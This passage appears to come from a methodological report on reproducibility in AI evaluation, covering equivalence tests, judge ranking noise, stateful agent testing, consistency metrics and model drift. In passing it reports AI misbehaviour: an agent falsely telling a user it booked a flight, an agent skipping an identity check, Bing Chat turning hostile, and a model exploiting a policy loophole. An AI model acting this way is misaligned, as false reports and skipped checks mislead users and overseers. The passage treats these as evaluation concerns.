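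Testing several wordings is worthwhile even if they aren't a random sample from a well-defined population, because ten runs of one wording provide no evidence about another. Suppose the five wordings in the invented example score 71, 69, 73, 68 and 70 per cent. The evaluator should publish all five scores alongside the average and its standard error. A reader who rejects the sampling assumption behind the standard error can still see that changing the wording moved the score by up to five points.

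## Deciding whether a pattern has repeated

Suppose one evaluator finds in June that a model gives a certain kind of response at a rate of 0.62, and a second evaluator repeats the test in July and finds 0.60, with 400 trials each. The rates look close, but the evaluators can claim that the pattern has repeated only if they have decided how large a difference they will accept and have enough data to check.

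### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

The usual significance test asks how surprising the gap would be if the true rates were identical. The standard error of the gap is

√[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 400] ≈ 0.034

The gap of 0.02 is about 0.6 standard errors, which gives a *p*-value of 0.56. If the true rates were identical, 56 per cent of such comparisons would show a gap at least this large. A gap of 0.02 would also be unsurprising if the true rate had fallen by seven percentage points, so this result does not show that the rate stayed the same, though many people would report it that way.

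Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a result can be non-significant because there is no meaningful difference or because the test was too small or too noisy to detect one. Researchers who treat such a result as proof of sameness are therefore more likely to conclude that nothing changed when their test is weak. If a response occurs in 15 of 20 trials in June and 10 of 20 in July, the difference is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although the observed rate has fallen by 25 percentage points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, cites a finding that about 38 per cent of articles with non-significant results in one psychology journal made this mistake by accepting the hypothesis of no effect.

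### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter, and requires evidence against it. The evaluator first chooses an equivalence band from −Δ to +Δ, within which a difference is too small to matter. If δ is the true difference, there are two hypotheses to reject:

δ ≤ −Δ  and  δ ≥ +Δ

With an observed difference *d* and a standard error SE, the evaluator calculates

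*z*(lower) = (*d* + Δ)/SE  *z*(upper) = (*d* − Δ)/SE

and concludes that the rates are equivalent if the first is at least 1.645 and the second is at most −1.645. Each is a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5 per cent, because the true difference cannot lie beyond both edges of the band at once. The procedure is known as TOST, for "two one-sided tests". It comes from drug research, where companies use it to show that two formulations are interchangeable. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that more powerful tests exist but that this one is the most common for comparing two groups.

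The same decision can be read from a confidence interval. The rates are equivalent if the whole 90 per cent interval for the difference lies inside the band. The interval is 90 per cent and not 95 because it leaves out 5 per cent on each side, one for each test. For rates of 0.62 and 0.60 and a band of ±0.05, the results are:

| | 400 trials in each run | 2,000 trials in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.034 | 0.015 |
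| *z*(lower) | 2.03 | 4.54 |
| *z*(upper) | −0.87 | −1.95 |
| 90% interval | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Conclusion | Unsettled | Equivalent, narrowly |

In the second column, the upper end of the interval is 0.045 before rounding, so it lies just inside the band.

The smaller test could not have succeeded, because its interval is about 0.11 wide and the band is 0.10 wide. Even two identical rates near 0.6 would have given an inconclusive result. An evaluator can calculate this before sending any requests. The larger test would succeed about 89 per cent of the time if the true rates were identical, but about 62 per cent of the time if they differed by 0.02. Raising the second figure to 80 per cent would take about 3,300 trials in each run.

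When a claim has a tolerance, the pattern has repeated if the new result's interval lies inside the tolerance band, has not repeated if it lies outside, and remains undecided if it crosses an edge. The claim for the essay test in the second section was a difference of 20 points with a tolerance of 5 either way, so its band runs from 15 to 25. The June result of 20.4 points, with a standard error of at most 2.0, has a 90 per cent interval of about 17 to 24, which supports the claim. A result of 9 points in December with the same standard error has an interval of about 6 to 12, which contradicts the claim unless ordinary variation between days is much larger than the standard error reflects.

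A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the band. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared 12 models across the two languages with a band of ±10 percentage points. On 900 matched pairs of puzzles per model, conventional tests detected a difference for four models. None of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test. This counts as the same performance only if ten points is a reasonable tolerance.

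### When trials are not independent

These calculations assume that every trial is independent. Suppose each 2,000-trial run took place on a single day, and the rate varies between days with a standard deviation of one percentage point, as in the invented example in the previous section. The standard error of the difference then rises from 0.015 to 0.021, and the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.014 to 0.054. This interval extends beyond the band, so the evaluator can no longer conclude that the pattern has repeated. Spreading each run over five days would bring the upper end back to about 0.047.

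The same issue affects Zhu and Zhang's two-day comparison of agreement within a day and across days, described in the third section. When they resampled whole test windows, only 87 per cent of the differences were within their band of ±0.03, so a 90 per cent interval could not fit inside it. The two-day experiment was therefore inconclusive by the standard of an equivalence test. In the five-day repeat, 99.8 per cent of the differences were inside the band, which is much better evidence that waiting a day made no important difference to the typical agreement.

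### Choosing the band

No formula can determine how large a difference must be to matter. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking for the smallest result that would change a decision. Some fields have a standard range, such as drug research, where two formulations count as bioequivalent if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of their averages lies between 0.80 and 1.25. AI evaluation has no comparable convention, so evaluators have to justify the range they choose for each use.

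If theory and practice offer no guidance, Lakens proposes setting the band to the smallest effect that the available sample can test with adequate power. This is risky for claims that a pattern has repeated, because a smaller sample produces a wider band. With 400 trials in each run, the band would be about ±0.10, and the interval from −0.04 to 0.08, which was inconclusive before, would count as equivalence. If the budget has to determine the band, the evaluator should say so, so that readers can decide whether a ten-point difference is acceptable.

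It can also help to report the result for more than one equivalence band. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight models with similarly large deviations on its fidelity measure were equivalent within ±5 points, with ±3 and ±7 as additional checks. It justified the five-point band by the gap of 30 to 48 points between these models and a high-fidelity group. This shows that the band is narrow compared with that gap, but not that a user could ignore a difference of five points.

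Setting the band after seeing the data defeats the purpose of the test, because the band can be drawn to fit almost any result. In practice, evaluators often do not state a band at all. In the preprint *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, one altered to run with fewer computing resources, performed as well as the original. The claims came from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None gave a numerical band in advance or came with the item-by-item results a reader would need to test the claim.

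### Running the same questions twice

When both runs use the same questions, the evaluator can compare the results question by question. If a share *p*(d) of the questions changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the score changes by *d*, the standard error over *n* questions is

√[(*p*(d) − *d*²) / *n*]

In the 100-question test, 12 answers became wrong and 10 became right, so *p*(d) is 0.22 and the score fell by two points. The standard error is 4.7 points, and the 90 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 6. A 100-question test with this much disagreement therefore cannot establish equivalence within five points.

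Singh collected 1,707 such comparisons between compressed and original models from public test results. The typical share of questions whose outcome changed was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. To claim that a model's individual answers have repeated, an evaluator needs a band for *p*(d) as well as for the score.

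Singh also calculates how many questions an equivalence test would need. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.7 per cent of them. For a band of ±2 points, and assuming no true difference, Singh's formula requires 2,730 problems for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence. That figure is too low because the formula allows for the estimate straying past only one edge of the band. With 2,730 problems, the chance would be about 60 per cent. The formula in Lakens covers both edges and gives about 3,800 problems. In both formulas, the number depends on how often the versions disagree and not directly on how difficult the questions are, and halving the width of the band quadruples it.

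### How the metric changes the verdict

An evaluator can reach different verdicts from the same data by counting agreement differently. In Zhu and Zhang's next-day replay, a judge ranked ten candidate solutions in response to each of 100 requests, and the evaluators compared the two sets of rankings in three ways:

| What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The complete ranking | 78 of 100, or 0.78 |
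| The top candidate | 95 of 100, or 0.95 |
| The order of each pair of candidates | 4,436 of 4,500, or 0.986 |

Ten candidates form 45 pairs. If two neighbours swap places, only one pair changes, so pairwise agreement for that request is still 0.978. The complete ranking no longer matches, but the top candidate changes only if the swap involves first place. The 64 changed pairs fell in 22 of the 100 rankings, so the other 78 matched completely. If the changes had been scattered independently over all 100, only about 52 would have matched.

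Chance also affects the three figures differently. Two random rankings of ten candidates would agree on half of the pairs on average, share a top candidate a tenth of the time, and almost never match completely. This higher rate of chance agreement accounts for some of the pairwise figure's advantage.

Stanford AIMS Lab describes a standard correction, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*(o) − *p*(e)) / (1 − *p*(e))

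Here *p*(o) is the observed agreement and *p*(e) the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge labels 95 per cent of replies "safe" in each of two runs, and the runs agree on 93 per cent of replies. Chance would produce agreement on 90.5 per cent, so kappa is only 0.26. If the judge had used "safe" and "unsafe" equally often, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.86. Kappa depends on the mix of cases, much as Zhu's reliability coefficient depended on the spread of the answers. The evaluator should therefore report the raw agreement and the mix of cases alongside kappa. For ratings on a scale, a weighted version counts a change from 1 to 2 as less serious than a change from 1 to 5.

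The metric should match the intended use. A company that deploys only the judge's top choice can use agreement on the top candidate. Researchers who train a model on pairs of better and worse answers need pairwise agreement, and someone who publishes the whole ranking needs agreement on the complete ranking, which is the strictest measure. Zhu and Zhang chose complete rankings and a threshold of 0.99 before the replay, so they reported a failure. None of the three figures reaches 0.99, but an evaluator who chose the metric and threshold after seeing the results could have required only 0.95 agreement on the top candidate and reported a success.

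### A ranking test that failed while the scores were stable

In an earlier experiment, Zhu and Zhang found that a judge's scores barely changed between two measurements while its rankings changed a great deal. They had one model write four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A second model, the judge, saw part or all of a solution and estimated the probability that it would end in a correct answer. The estimates averaged over both assignments of the letters A and B, as described in the second section. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session, having set two requirements in advance:

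| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Median change in the estimated probability of at most 0.03 | 0.0067, passed |
| Median rank correlation between the two orderings of at least 0.90 | 0.400, failed |

The failure was widespread, with correlations below 0.90 in 29 of the 31 groups of four solutions for which one could be calculated.

Both results can be true. Suppose the judge gives four solutions probabilities of 0.991, 0.992, 0.993 and 0.994, and on the repeat gives them 0.993, 0.991, 0.994 and 0.992. No probability changes by more than 0.002, but the rank correlation between the two orderings is zero.

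The real gaps were far smaller than that. In the typical group, the two closest solutions differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The judge's estimates typically moved by 0.0067 between measurements, about 20 million times as much, so noise decided the order of the closest solutions. Twelve of the 32 repeated groups contained exact ties. Even the median gap between the highest and lowest of the four solutions was only 0.0114.

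In such small groups, even a slight change in order also lowered the rank correlation sharply. With four solutions and no ties, swapping one pair of neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.8. Ties aside, a threshold of 0.90 therefore required more than half of the groups to repeat their order exactly.

About 78 per cent of the solutions were correct, and only 16 per cent of the problems had both correct and incorrect solutions among their four, so most groups offered little to rank. The median correlation was highest, at 0.77, when the judge was shown half of each solution, and zero when it was shown a quarter or the whole. Zhu and Zhang's explanation is that the solutions had barely diverged after a quarter, and that once the judge had the final answers, it gave nearly the same probability to all equally correct solutions.

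Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their own task design produced this extreme case. A judge that compares clearly better and worse answers may be far more stable, so 0.400 is not an estimate of how well model judges rank in general. More broadly, they point out that they set the threshold without knowing how small the gaps were. Ordinary leaderboards have a milder form of this problem. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that models whose scores differ by less than the measurement error may swap places when someone repeats the test.

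### Why 748,000 calls would not have helped

A natural response to noise is to take more measurements. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design in which the judge answers "correct" or "incorrect" many times for each solution, and the share of "correct" answers replaces the single estimate. They treated the probabilities they had already measured as the true ones and simulated the ranking test 500 times for each of seven sample sizes. Three of them are shown here:

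| Answers per measurement | Total calls | Standard error at a probability of 0.5 | Median rank correlation | Simulations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11,968 | 0.157 | 0.333 | 0 of 500 |
| 100 | 149,600 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0 of 500 |
| 500 | 748,000 | 0.022 | 0.566 | 0 of 500 |

Increasing the sample improved the correlation, but not enough. Averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of answers, but it doesn't widen the gaps between solutions. If two solutions have probabilities near 0.5 that differ by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, it would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ answers per solution to shrink the standard error to the size of the gap. More answers wouldn't help rank solutions that are exactly tied, because neither order is correct.

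The simulation used noisy estimates as if they were true probabilities, and it covers only this set of solutions. It still shows that an evaluator should find out whether there is a difference to detect before collecting a larger sample.

In analytical chemistry, a method's *detection limit* is the smallest amount of a substance that it can reliably distinguish from none. Zhu and Zhang looked for a similar limit in the experiment with constructed errors from the second section. Even when the error was below 0.1 per cent, the judge ranked the correct solution higher in 76 per cent of 96 comparisons, against 50 per cent expected by chance. The limit for those solutions must therefore be below 0.1 per cent, but the test did not locate it. A single limit would also be misleading because the type of error mattered more than its size. Zhu and Zhang say that applying the limit to the solutions in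 their next-day replay would need a separate argument.

### Pilot, simulate, then fix the threshold

Zhu and Zhang had set both of the thresholds they failed, 0.90 for rank correlation and 0.99 for complete rankings, without measuring what the judge could achieve. They now recommend doing the work in this order:

1. Run a small pilot to measure the noise between identical requests and the gaps between the things being compared.
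2. Simulate the planned test many times for a good instrument and for a bad one, where "instrument" means the judge together with its prompt, platform and scoring rule. The good one should pass at least 90 per cent of the time and the bad one at most 10 per cent.
3. Fix the metric, the threshold and the number of requests only if the simulation meets both conditions. Otherwise, change the design and simulate it again.

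The complete-ranking test is simple enough to work through. Suppose a pilot finds that identical requests produce the same ranking about 80 per cent of the time, and the evaluator decides that 65 per cent would be too unstable to use. If 100 replays are independent, the chances of passing are:

| True agreement | Threshold of 99 matches | Threshold of 74 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Almost zero | 4% |
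| 0.80 | Almost zero | 94% |
| 0.99 | 74% | Almost 100% |

The first threshold fails both usable and unusable judges, so it cannot tell them apart. Even a judge with a true agreement of 0.99 would fail about a quarter of the time. The second threshold meets both conditions. If the evaluator wanted to reject a true agreement of 0.75 instead of 0.65, no threshold would work with 100 replays, and the test would need roughly 460 replays. A more realistic simulation would also let agreement vary between days, as it did on the Qwen endpoint.

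An evaluator could abuse this procedure by lowering the threshold until the available judge passes. The pilot shows only what a judge can achieve, so the threshold has to be based on the intended use. If the application needs 99 per cent agreement and the pilot finds 80, the judge is unsuitable, and the evaluator has learned this without running a full study. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot of about a thousand calls, about 2 per cent of the 52,988 requests they attempted in the two campaigns, would have exposed both problems.

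For ranking tests, they also recommend counting only *informative pairs*, which are pairs of candidates whose gap in the pilot is larger than the noise. The evaluator has to set this rule before the main test and report how many pairs it excludes. In their own data, the judge's estimate moved by more than 0.08 in 5 per cent of repeated measurements, and requiring a gap that large would have left at least half of the groups with no pairs. It would have been better to build a set of solutions with real differences, for example by choosing problems that the first model solves about half of the time or by inserting known errors.

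### Combining several rankings

An evaluator who needs a complete ranking can ask for it several times and combine the results. One method, the Borda count, gives each candidate points for its position in every ranking and then orders the candidates by their totals. Zhu and Zhang simulated this using the amount of disagreement they had measured on the Qwen endpoint, and calculated how often two independently combined rankings would match exactly:

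| Rankings combined | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.999 |

This is consistent with the simulation in which 748,000 calls were not enough, because the effect of combining rankings depends on how often a given pair of candidates swaps. Suppose the judge puts *A* above *B* in 90 per cent of its rankings. Two single rankings agree on the pair 82 per cent of the time, and two combinations of nine agree 99.8 per cent of the time, because the majority is almost always the same. If the judge puts *A* first half the time, two combinations agree 50 per cent of the time, however many rankings go into them.

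The simulated gain therefore depends on the pattern of disagreement. Zhu and Zhang modelled disagreement as swaps between neighbouring candidates and set the swap rate to match the agreement between single rankings. If a few nearly tied pairs cause most of the swaps on the real endpoint, combining rankings will help less. Zhu and Zhang present the figures as a guide to planning a test on that endpoint, and other endpoints would need their own pilots.

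The evaluator has to decide in advance how many rankings to collect, how to combine them and how to handle ties, and then keep every ranking. Almost any judge would eventually give two matching rankings if the evaluator repeated the request until that happened. Combining rankings does not remove systematic errors, such as a preference for whichever candidate comes first, so the evaluator should vary the order of the candidates between requests.

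A successful test of this kind supports a claim only about the combined ranking. If a company's product queries the judge once per decision, its users get the agreement of a single ranking, even if the evaluator's combination of nine rankings is almost perfectly repeatable. Single-ranking agreement was about 0.80 on this endpoint.

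## Testing systems that carry state between steps and sessions

In the essay test and the ranking replays, every request opened a new conversation, so one reply could not influence the next. Many AI products, however, carry state between requests. An assistant may remember what a user told it last week, and an agent may edit files or issue a refund. When an evaluator repeats a task on such a system, the second trial may start from a different state than the first.

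### How one trial affects the next

Let *s*ₜ be the state before trial *t*, *x*ₜ the request and *y*ₜ the result. Then

*y*ₜ depends on *x*ₜ, *s*ₜ and chance

*s*ₜ₊₁ depends on *s*ₜ, *x*ₜ and *y*ₜ

Sending the same request again repeats the trial only if the state is also the same. Conversation history changes that state. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (Lee and Park, 2026) points out that the model itself retains nothing between calls. Chat software therefore resends the earlier messages with each new one. Saved memory similarly carries information across conversations. An agent can also leave files behind or change a database that its tools will read in the next trial.

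Suppose an evaluator asks a customer-service agent ten times to refund the same order. The agent issues the refund in the first trial. In the other nine, it finds that the customer already has the money and correctly declines. The evaluator records a success rate of 10 per cent, although the agent made no mistakes. State left over from earlier trials can also inflate a score, as when a programming agent finds its own earlier solution in the folder and passes every trial after the first.

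Carry-over can also make a system look more consistent than it is. For example, an assistant might be equally likely to approve or reject a certain insurance claim the first time, but then save its decision and follow it from then on. Ten trials in one account would give ten approvals or ten rejections. A second evaluator who ran ten trials in a new account would have an even chance of getting ten of the opposite result.

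An agent's reply may not reveal what the agent changed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a trial, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent can tell the user it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The next trial starts from that database, so the evaluator should inspect it after each trial.

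### Resets, random order and paired histories

The simplest remedy is to start every trial from the same state. For an agent, the evaluator can restore the files and database from a saved copy and compare hashes to confirm that nothing differs. For a product with memory, the evaluator can use a new account, which has no saved notes, although the provider may give new accounts different default settings. To check for leaks, the evaluator can mention an invented word in one session and ask about it in the next. The sessions are not separate if the answer draws on the earlier mention, but other information may still have carried over even if it doesn't.

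A clean environment can still contain hints. Microsoft (2026) warns developers that user names, workspace paths and directory names can skew an agent's behaviour, so even an empty folder called "refund-test-fail" may affect the result.

When a full reset is impossible, the evaluator can randomise the order of the trials. Suppose she compares two sets of instructions, A and B, in the same account, and each would succeed on 60 per cent of tasks in a new account. Working under A leaves useful notes that raise B's later success rate to 66 per cent, while B leaves nothing useful. If A always goes first, B appears six points better. Having each go first in half of the sessions only reduces this apparent advantage to three points. She can remove it by comparing only the first part of each session, but this discards half the data.

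The order of questions in a questionnaire also affects the answers. Psychologists have long studied this effect, but *CAPE* (2025) notes that personality tests of language models mostly ignore the preceding conversation.

The evaluator can measure the effect of history by sending the same final request with and without it. In the essay test, she might submit each essay in a new conversation, after ten messages about an unrelated subject, and after ten messages in which the user describes recent rejections. If the rates of favourable verdicts were 41, 44 and 56 per cent (invented figures), the unrelated conversation would have added 3 points and the talk of rejection another 12. She needs the unrelated conversation to distinguish the effect of the subject from the effect of having any earlier messages.

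Many endpoints let the evaluator supply the whole history, including the assistant's earlier replies, so every trial can have identical text before the final request. In a finished product, the assistant writes its own replies and each conversation develops differently, so the sampling unit is the conversation. Fifty conversations of twenty messages each provide fifty independent samples, not a thousand.

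A noise floor measured in new conversations can miss drift within a single conversation. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports two experiments in which models played patients and answered a standard questionnaire. Across 50 separate conversations, scores typically varied by 2 to 4 per cent of the mean for five of the six models. But over a single conversation with nine neutral exchanges, scores rose for four of the five models tested.

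*Stable Personas* (2026) found that observers can detect drift that doesn't show up in the models' descriptions of themselves. Between the 6th and 18th turns, those descriptions hardly changed, but observer ratings of the same personas fell by 3.5 points for strongly expressed ones and 2.4 points for moderate ones.

### When a reset would remove the behaviour

Some behaviour appears only after a long history. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose persona drifted during long conversations in 2023 and sometimes became hostile or declared affection for the user. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. An evaluator who asked one question per conversation could have sent thousands of requests without seeing the problem.

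To test claims about long use, an evaluator should reset the system between histories but not within them. She could take 40 new accounts through the same four weeks of scripted requests and then compare them. If she can copy the state, she can also start several continuations from the same point. These continuations differ only because of chance in the final step, while the accounts also differ because of how their histories developed. Outside evaluators can rarely copy an account. Even for developers, Rabanser and colleagues list it as an open question whether a sufficient copy of an agent's state would contain the full text, a summary, an explicit plan or something else.

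A simple way to test how a system handles conversation history is to have the user change their mind. If someone asks for a hotel in the north and then says they would prefer the south, the first request remains in the conversation. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) gave eight open-weight models pairs of dialogues with the same two candidate values, where only a final cue showed which value was valid. A model got credit only if it chose correctly in both dialogues, so one that always favoured the same value would score zero. Scores ranged from 2.7 per cent for a small Qwen model to 72.1 per cent for a large Llama model.

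Dokme and Heck also examined simulated conversations in which a model had searched for an outdated value. Repeating the search while blocking the model from using the passage containing the old value corrected 17 of 28 errors by the small Qwen model and 47 of 121 by a small Llama model. Blocking random or unrelated passages corrected only 7 to 11 per cent. The old passage therefore caused some of the errors, though not most of the Llama model's. The experiment required access to the models' internal activity and used two collections of task dialogues, so it doesn't show how often a commercial assistant makes this mistake. An evaluator working through an endpoint could still use similar pairs of dialogues.

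Lee and Park studied repeated decisions in Korean-language scenarios involving students. Before choosing an action, a model had to list the facts, its assumptions, and any emotional or priority signals. Across 12 newer models, the chosen action changed between the first and second turns in 38.5 per cent of comparisons when the software did not carry the first answer forward, and in 6.9 per cent when it did. Rates for individual models ranged from almost zero to about 85 per cent.

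The answer carried forward included the chosen action, so a model could stay consistent by repeating it. The lower rate is useful evidence about decisions within one history, but it doesn't show that two users with the same problem would get the same decision. Lee and Park say they measured consistency, not whether the decisions were good. They disclose that one of them has applied for patents on parts of the method.

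### Consistency of outcome, path and resource use

Once each trial starts from the same state, the evaluator can ask how consistently an agent performs. Rabanser and colleagues measure this separately for the outcome, the path and the resources used. For *T* tasks, where *p*ₜ is the success rate on task *t*, outcome consistency is

*C*(out) = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose agent A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while agent B solves every task half the time. Both agents have 50% accuracy, but each task contributes 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B.

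| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |
| Average chance of at least one success in three runs | 50% | 87.5% |
| Average chance of three successes in three runs | 50% | 12.5% |
| Expected consistency estimate from five runs | 1 | 0.2 |

Developers often report the chance of at least one success in *k* runs as pass@*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed as pass^*k*. Anthropic recommends the first when one good solution is enough and the second when users need the agent to work every time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that failures on a fixed set of tasks allow targeted mitigation, whereas unpredictable failures do not. For example, a company could avoid giving an agent the tasks it consistently fails, but this wouldn't work if the agent might fail unpredictably on any task.

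The last row of the table shows a bias. In five runs, agent B cannot succeed exactly two and a half times, so its estimate for a task is never zero. It gets two or three successes with probability 10/16, one or four with probability 5/16, and none or five with probability 1/16. The corresponding scores are 0.04, 0.36 and 1, which average 0.2. In general, with *K* independent runs, the expected score for a task is

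(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*

Estimates from few runs therefore overstate consistency, and testing more tasks doesn't remove this bias. Rabanser and colleagues use five runs and the uncorrected formula. An evaluator can correct an estimate *C* from *K* runs by replacing it with (*KC* − 1)/(*K* − 1), which turns 0.6 from five runs into 0.5. If every agent gets five runs, the bias shrinks the expected differences between agents by a fifth but doesn't change their expected order. The bias can mislead someone who compares a score from five runs with one from twenty.

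Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but this is only partly true of outcome consistency. An agent that fails every task on every run scores 1, the maximum. At an accuracy of 0.9, the true score cannot fall below 0.64, while at 0.5 it can be anything from 0 to 1. The measure is therefore most informative when comparing agents with similar accuracy.

They measure the path in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. They average each measure over all pairs of runs and subtract the result from 1. Suppose one run is search, read, edit, test and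 another is search, edit, read, test. The action frequencies are identical, so the first score is 1. Matching the order takes two substitutions in a sequence of four actions, so the second score is 0.5.

For resources such as cost, time and the number of calls, they divide each resource's standard deviation across runs by its mean, then average these ratios. If that average is *v*, the consistency score is exp(−*v*). In one of their illustrations, an agent uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run and 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on the next. Those two runs would score about 0.4.

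### What the agent study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted the 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing, files and code, and 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it.

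Outcome consistency was low across the models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents were considerably more consistent in the types of action they used than in the order they took them. Their use of resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. This may also be partly because weaker models fail the same tasks every time, which the outcome measure counts as consistency. The researchers give that explanation for some models' higher consistency on GAIA's harder tasks.

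They also reworded each task five times, introduced simulated faults into 20 per cent of tool calls, and changed data formats. Most agents coped well with faults and new formats, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. The study's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agents' confidence estimates. Over about two years of releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

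These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold. Some of the variation may come from outside the agent. GAIA agents browsed the live web, where pages can change between runs, and τ-bench uses a language model to play the customer. Reasoning models ran at their providers' default settings, so their runs may have included deliberate randomness that the other models' runs did not. Rabanser and colleagues add that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at settings that maximise accuracy.

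### Do different paths matter?

An agent that reaches the right result by different routes may be just as useful as one that always takes the same route. Rabanser and colleagues agree, noting that variety is desirable in a brainstorming tool and that an agent with several strategies may cope better with obstacles. Evaluators can therefore leave path consistency out of the overall score. The path matters more when a company has to audit it. In one example from the paper, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offers a booking reference. Someone who guessed the reference could exploit the same shortcut.

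Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, examined which kinds of variation predict failure. Six models, all now old, performed 19 tasks ten times each with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The similarity of tool order between runs averaged 0.87, while agreement in the details given to the tools, such as dates and search terms, averaged 0.69. Agents succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time in the half of the conditions with more consistent tool order, and 61.2 per cent of the time in the other half. Variation in the details was not significantly related to success, and Yagubyan calls it benign.

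Neither conclusion is secure. The scoring rules required an agent to call particular tools, so a run could fail just because it used others. The correlation between success and agreement on details was 0.12, with a *p*-value of 0.31. This implies a 95 per cent interval from about −0.1 to 0.3, with an upper end close to the correlation of 0.32 that Yagubyan found for tool order. The test was too imprecise to show that varying the details is harmless, and varying some of them obviously isn't, such as which account receives a refund.

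*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that, across 8,000 runs, agents that used fewer distinct sequences of actions tended to answer correctly more often. The paper identifies task difficulty as a confounder, since difficult tasks may cause both varied paths and wrong answers. The correlation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 0.01 when the analysis controlled for difficulty. The paper attributes this to a lack of variation, because that model was consistently correct on 68 per cent of tasks.

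A scorer can also penalise a good solution because nobody anticipated it. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, even though the solution was better for the customer. The airline might object to the loophole, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether such solutions are acceptable. For a refund agent, she could require an identity check before the agent opens the account, forbid refunds larger than the original payment, and allow the remaining steps in any order. She would then report how often the agent reached the correct final state and how often it followed both rules.

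## Detecting that the platform has changed

Restoring an agent's files and memory gives every trial the same starting point only if the provider doesn't change the platform between trials. An evaluator whose tests last more than a few days needs a way to detect such changes.

### Documented changes

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of two OpenAI models. They asked each model whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June snapshot did not follow an instruction to think step by step. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

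They also gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey, and 27 per cent of its answers changed between March and June. Two runs of the same snapshot disagreed on 2.8 per cent of answers for March and 7.0 per cent for June, so the change was much larger than the variation between runs. But the two snapshots had different names and nobody had claimed they were the same model, so the study measured the difference between two known versions, which is easier than noticing an unannounced change. *ChatLog* (2023) came closer to monitoring by sending ChatGPT the same questions from 21 benchmarks at daily and monthly intervals.

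Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* replied that a model may have a capability that a particular prompt does not elicit, and that the study showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. The essay added 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite".

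Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers, and the figures above come from their revised version. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50 per cent on that balanced set, whereas the March snapshot scored 84. The two findings may still be compatible. The essay used only composites with no factor below 30, but roughly 95 per cent of the composites in this range have one. The March snapshot may have classified composites with a small factor correctly and answered "prime" for every other number.

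The programming result also needs qualifying, because the June snapshot had added formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, its success rate was 70 per cent, compared with 52 per cent in March. It therefore wrote better programs, but most of its replies would have failed in a company's software that ran them unedited. The essay acknowledges this, and says that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of capability.

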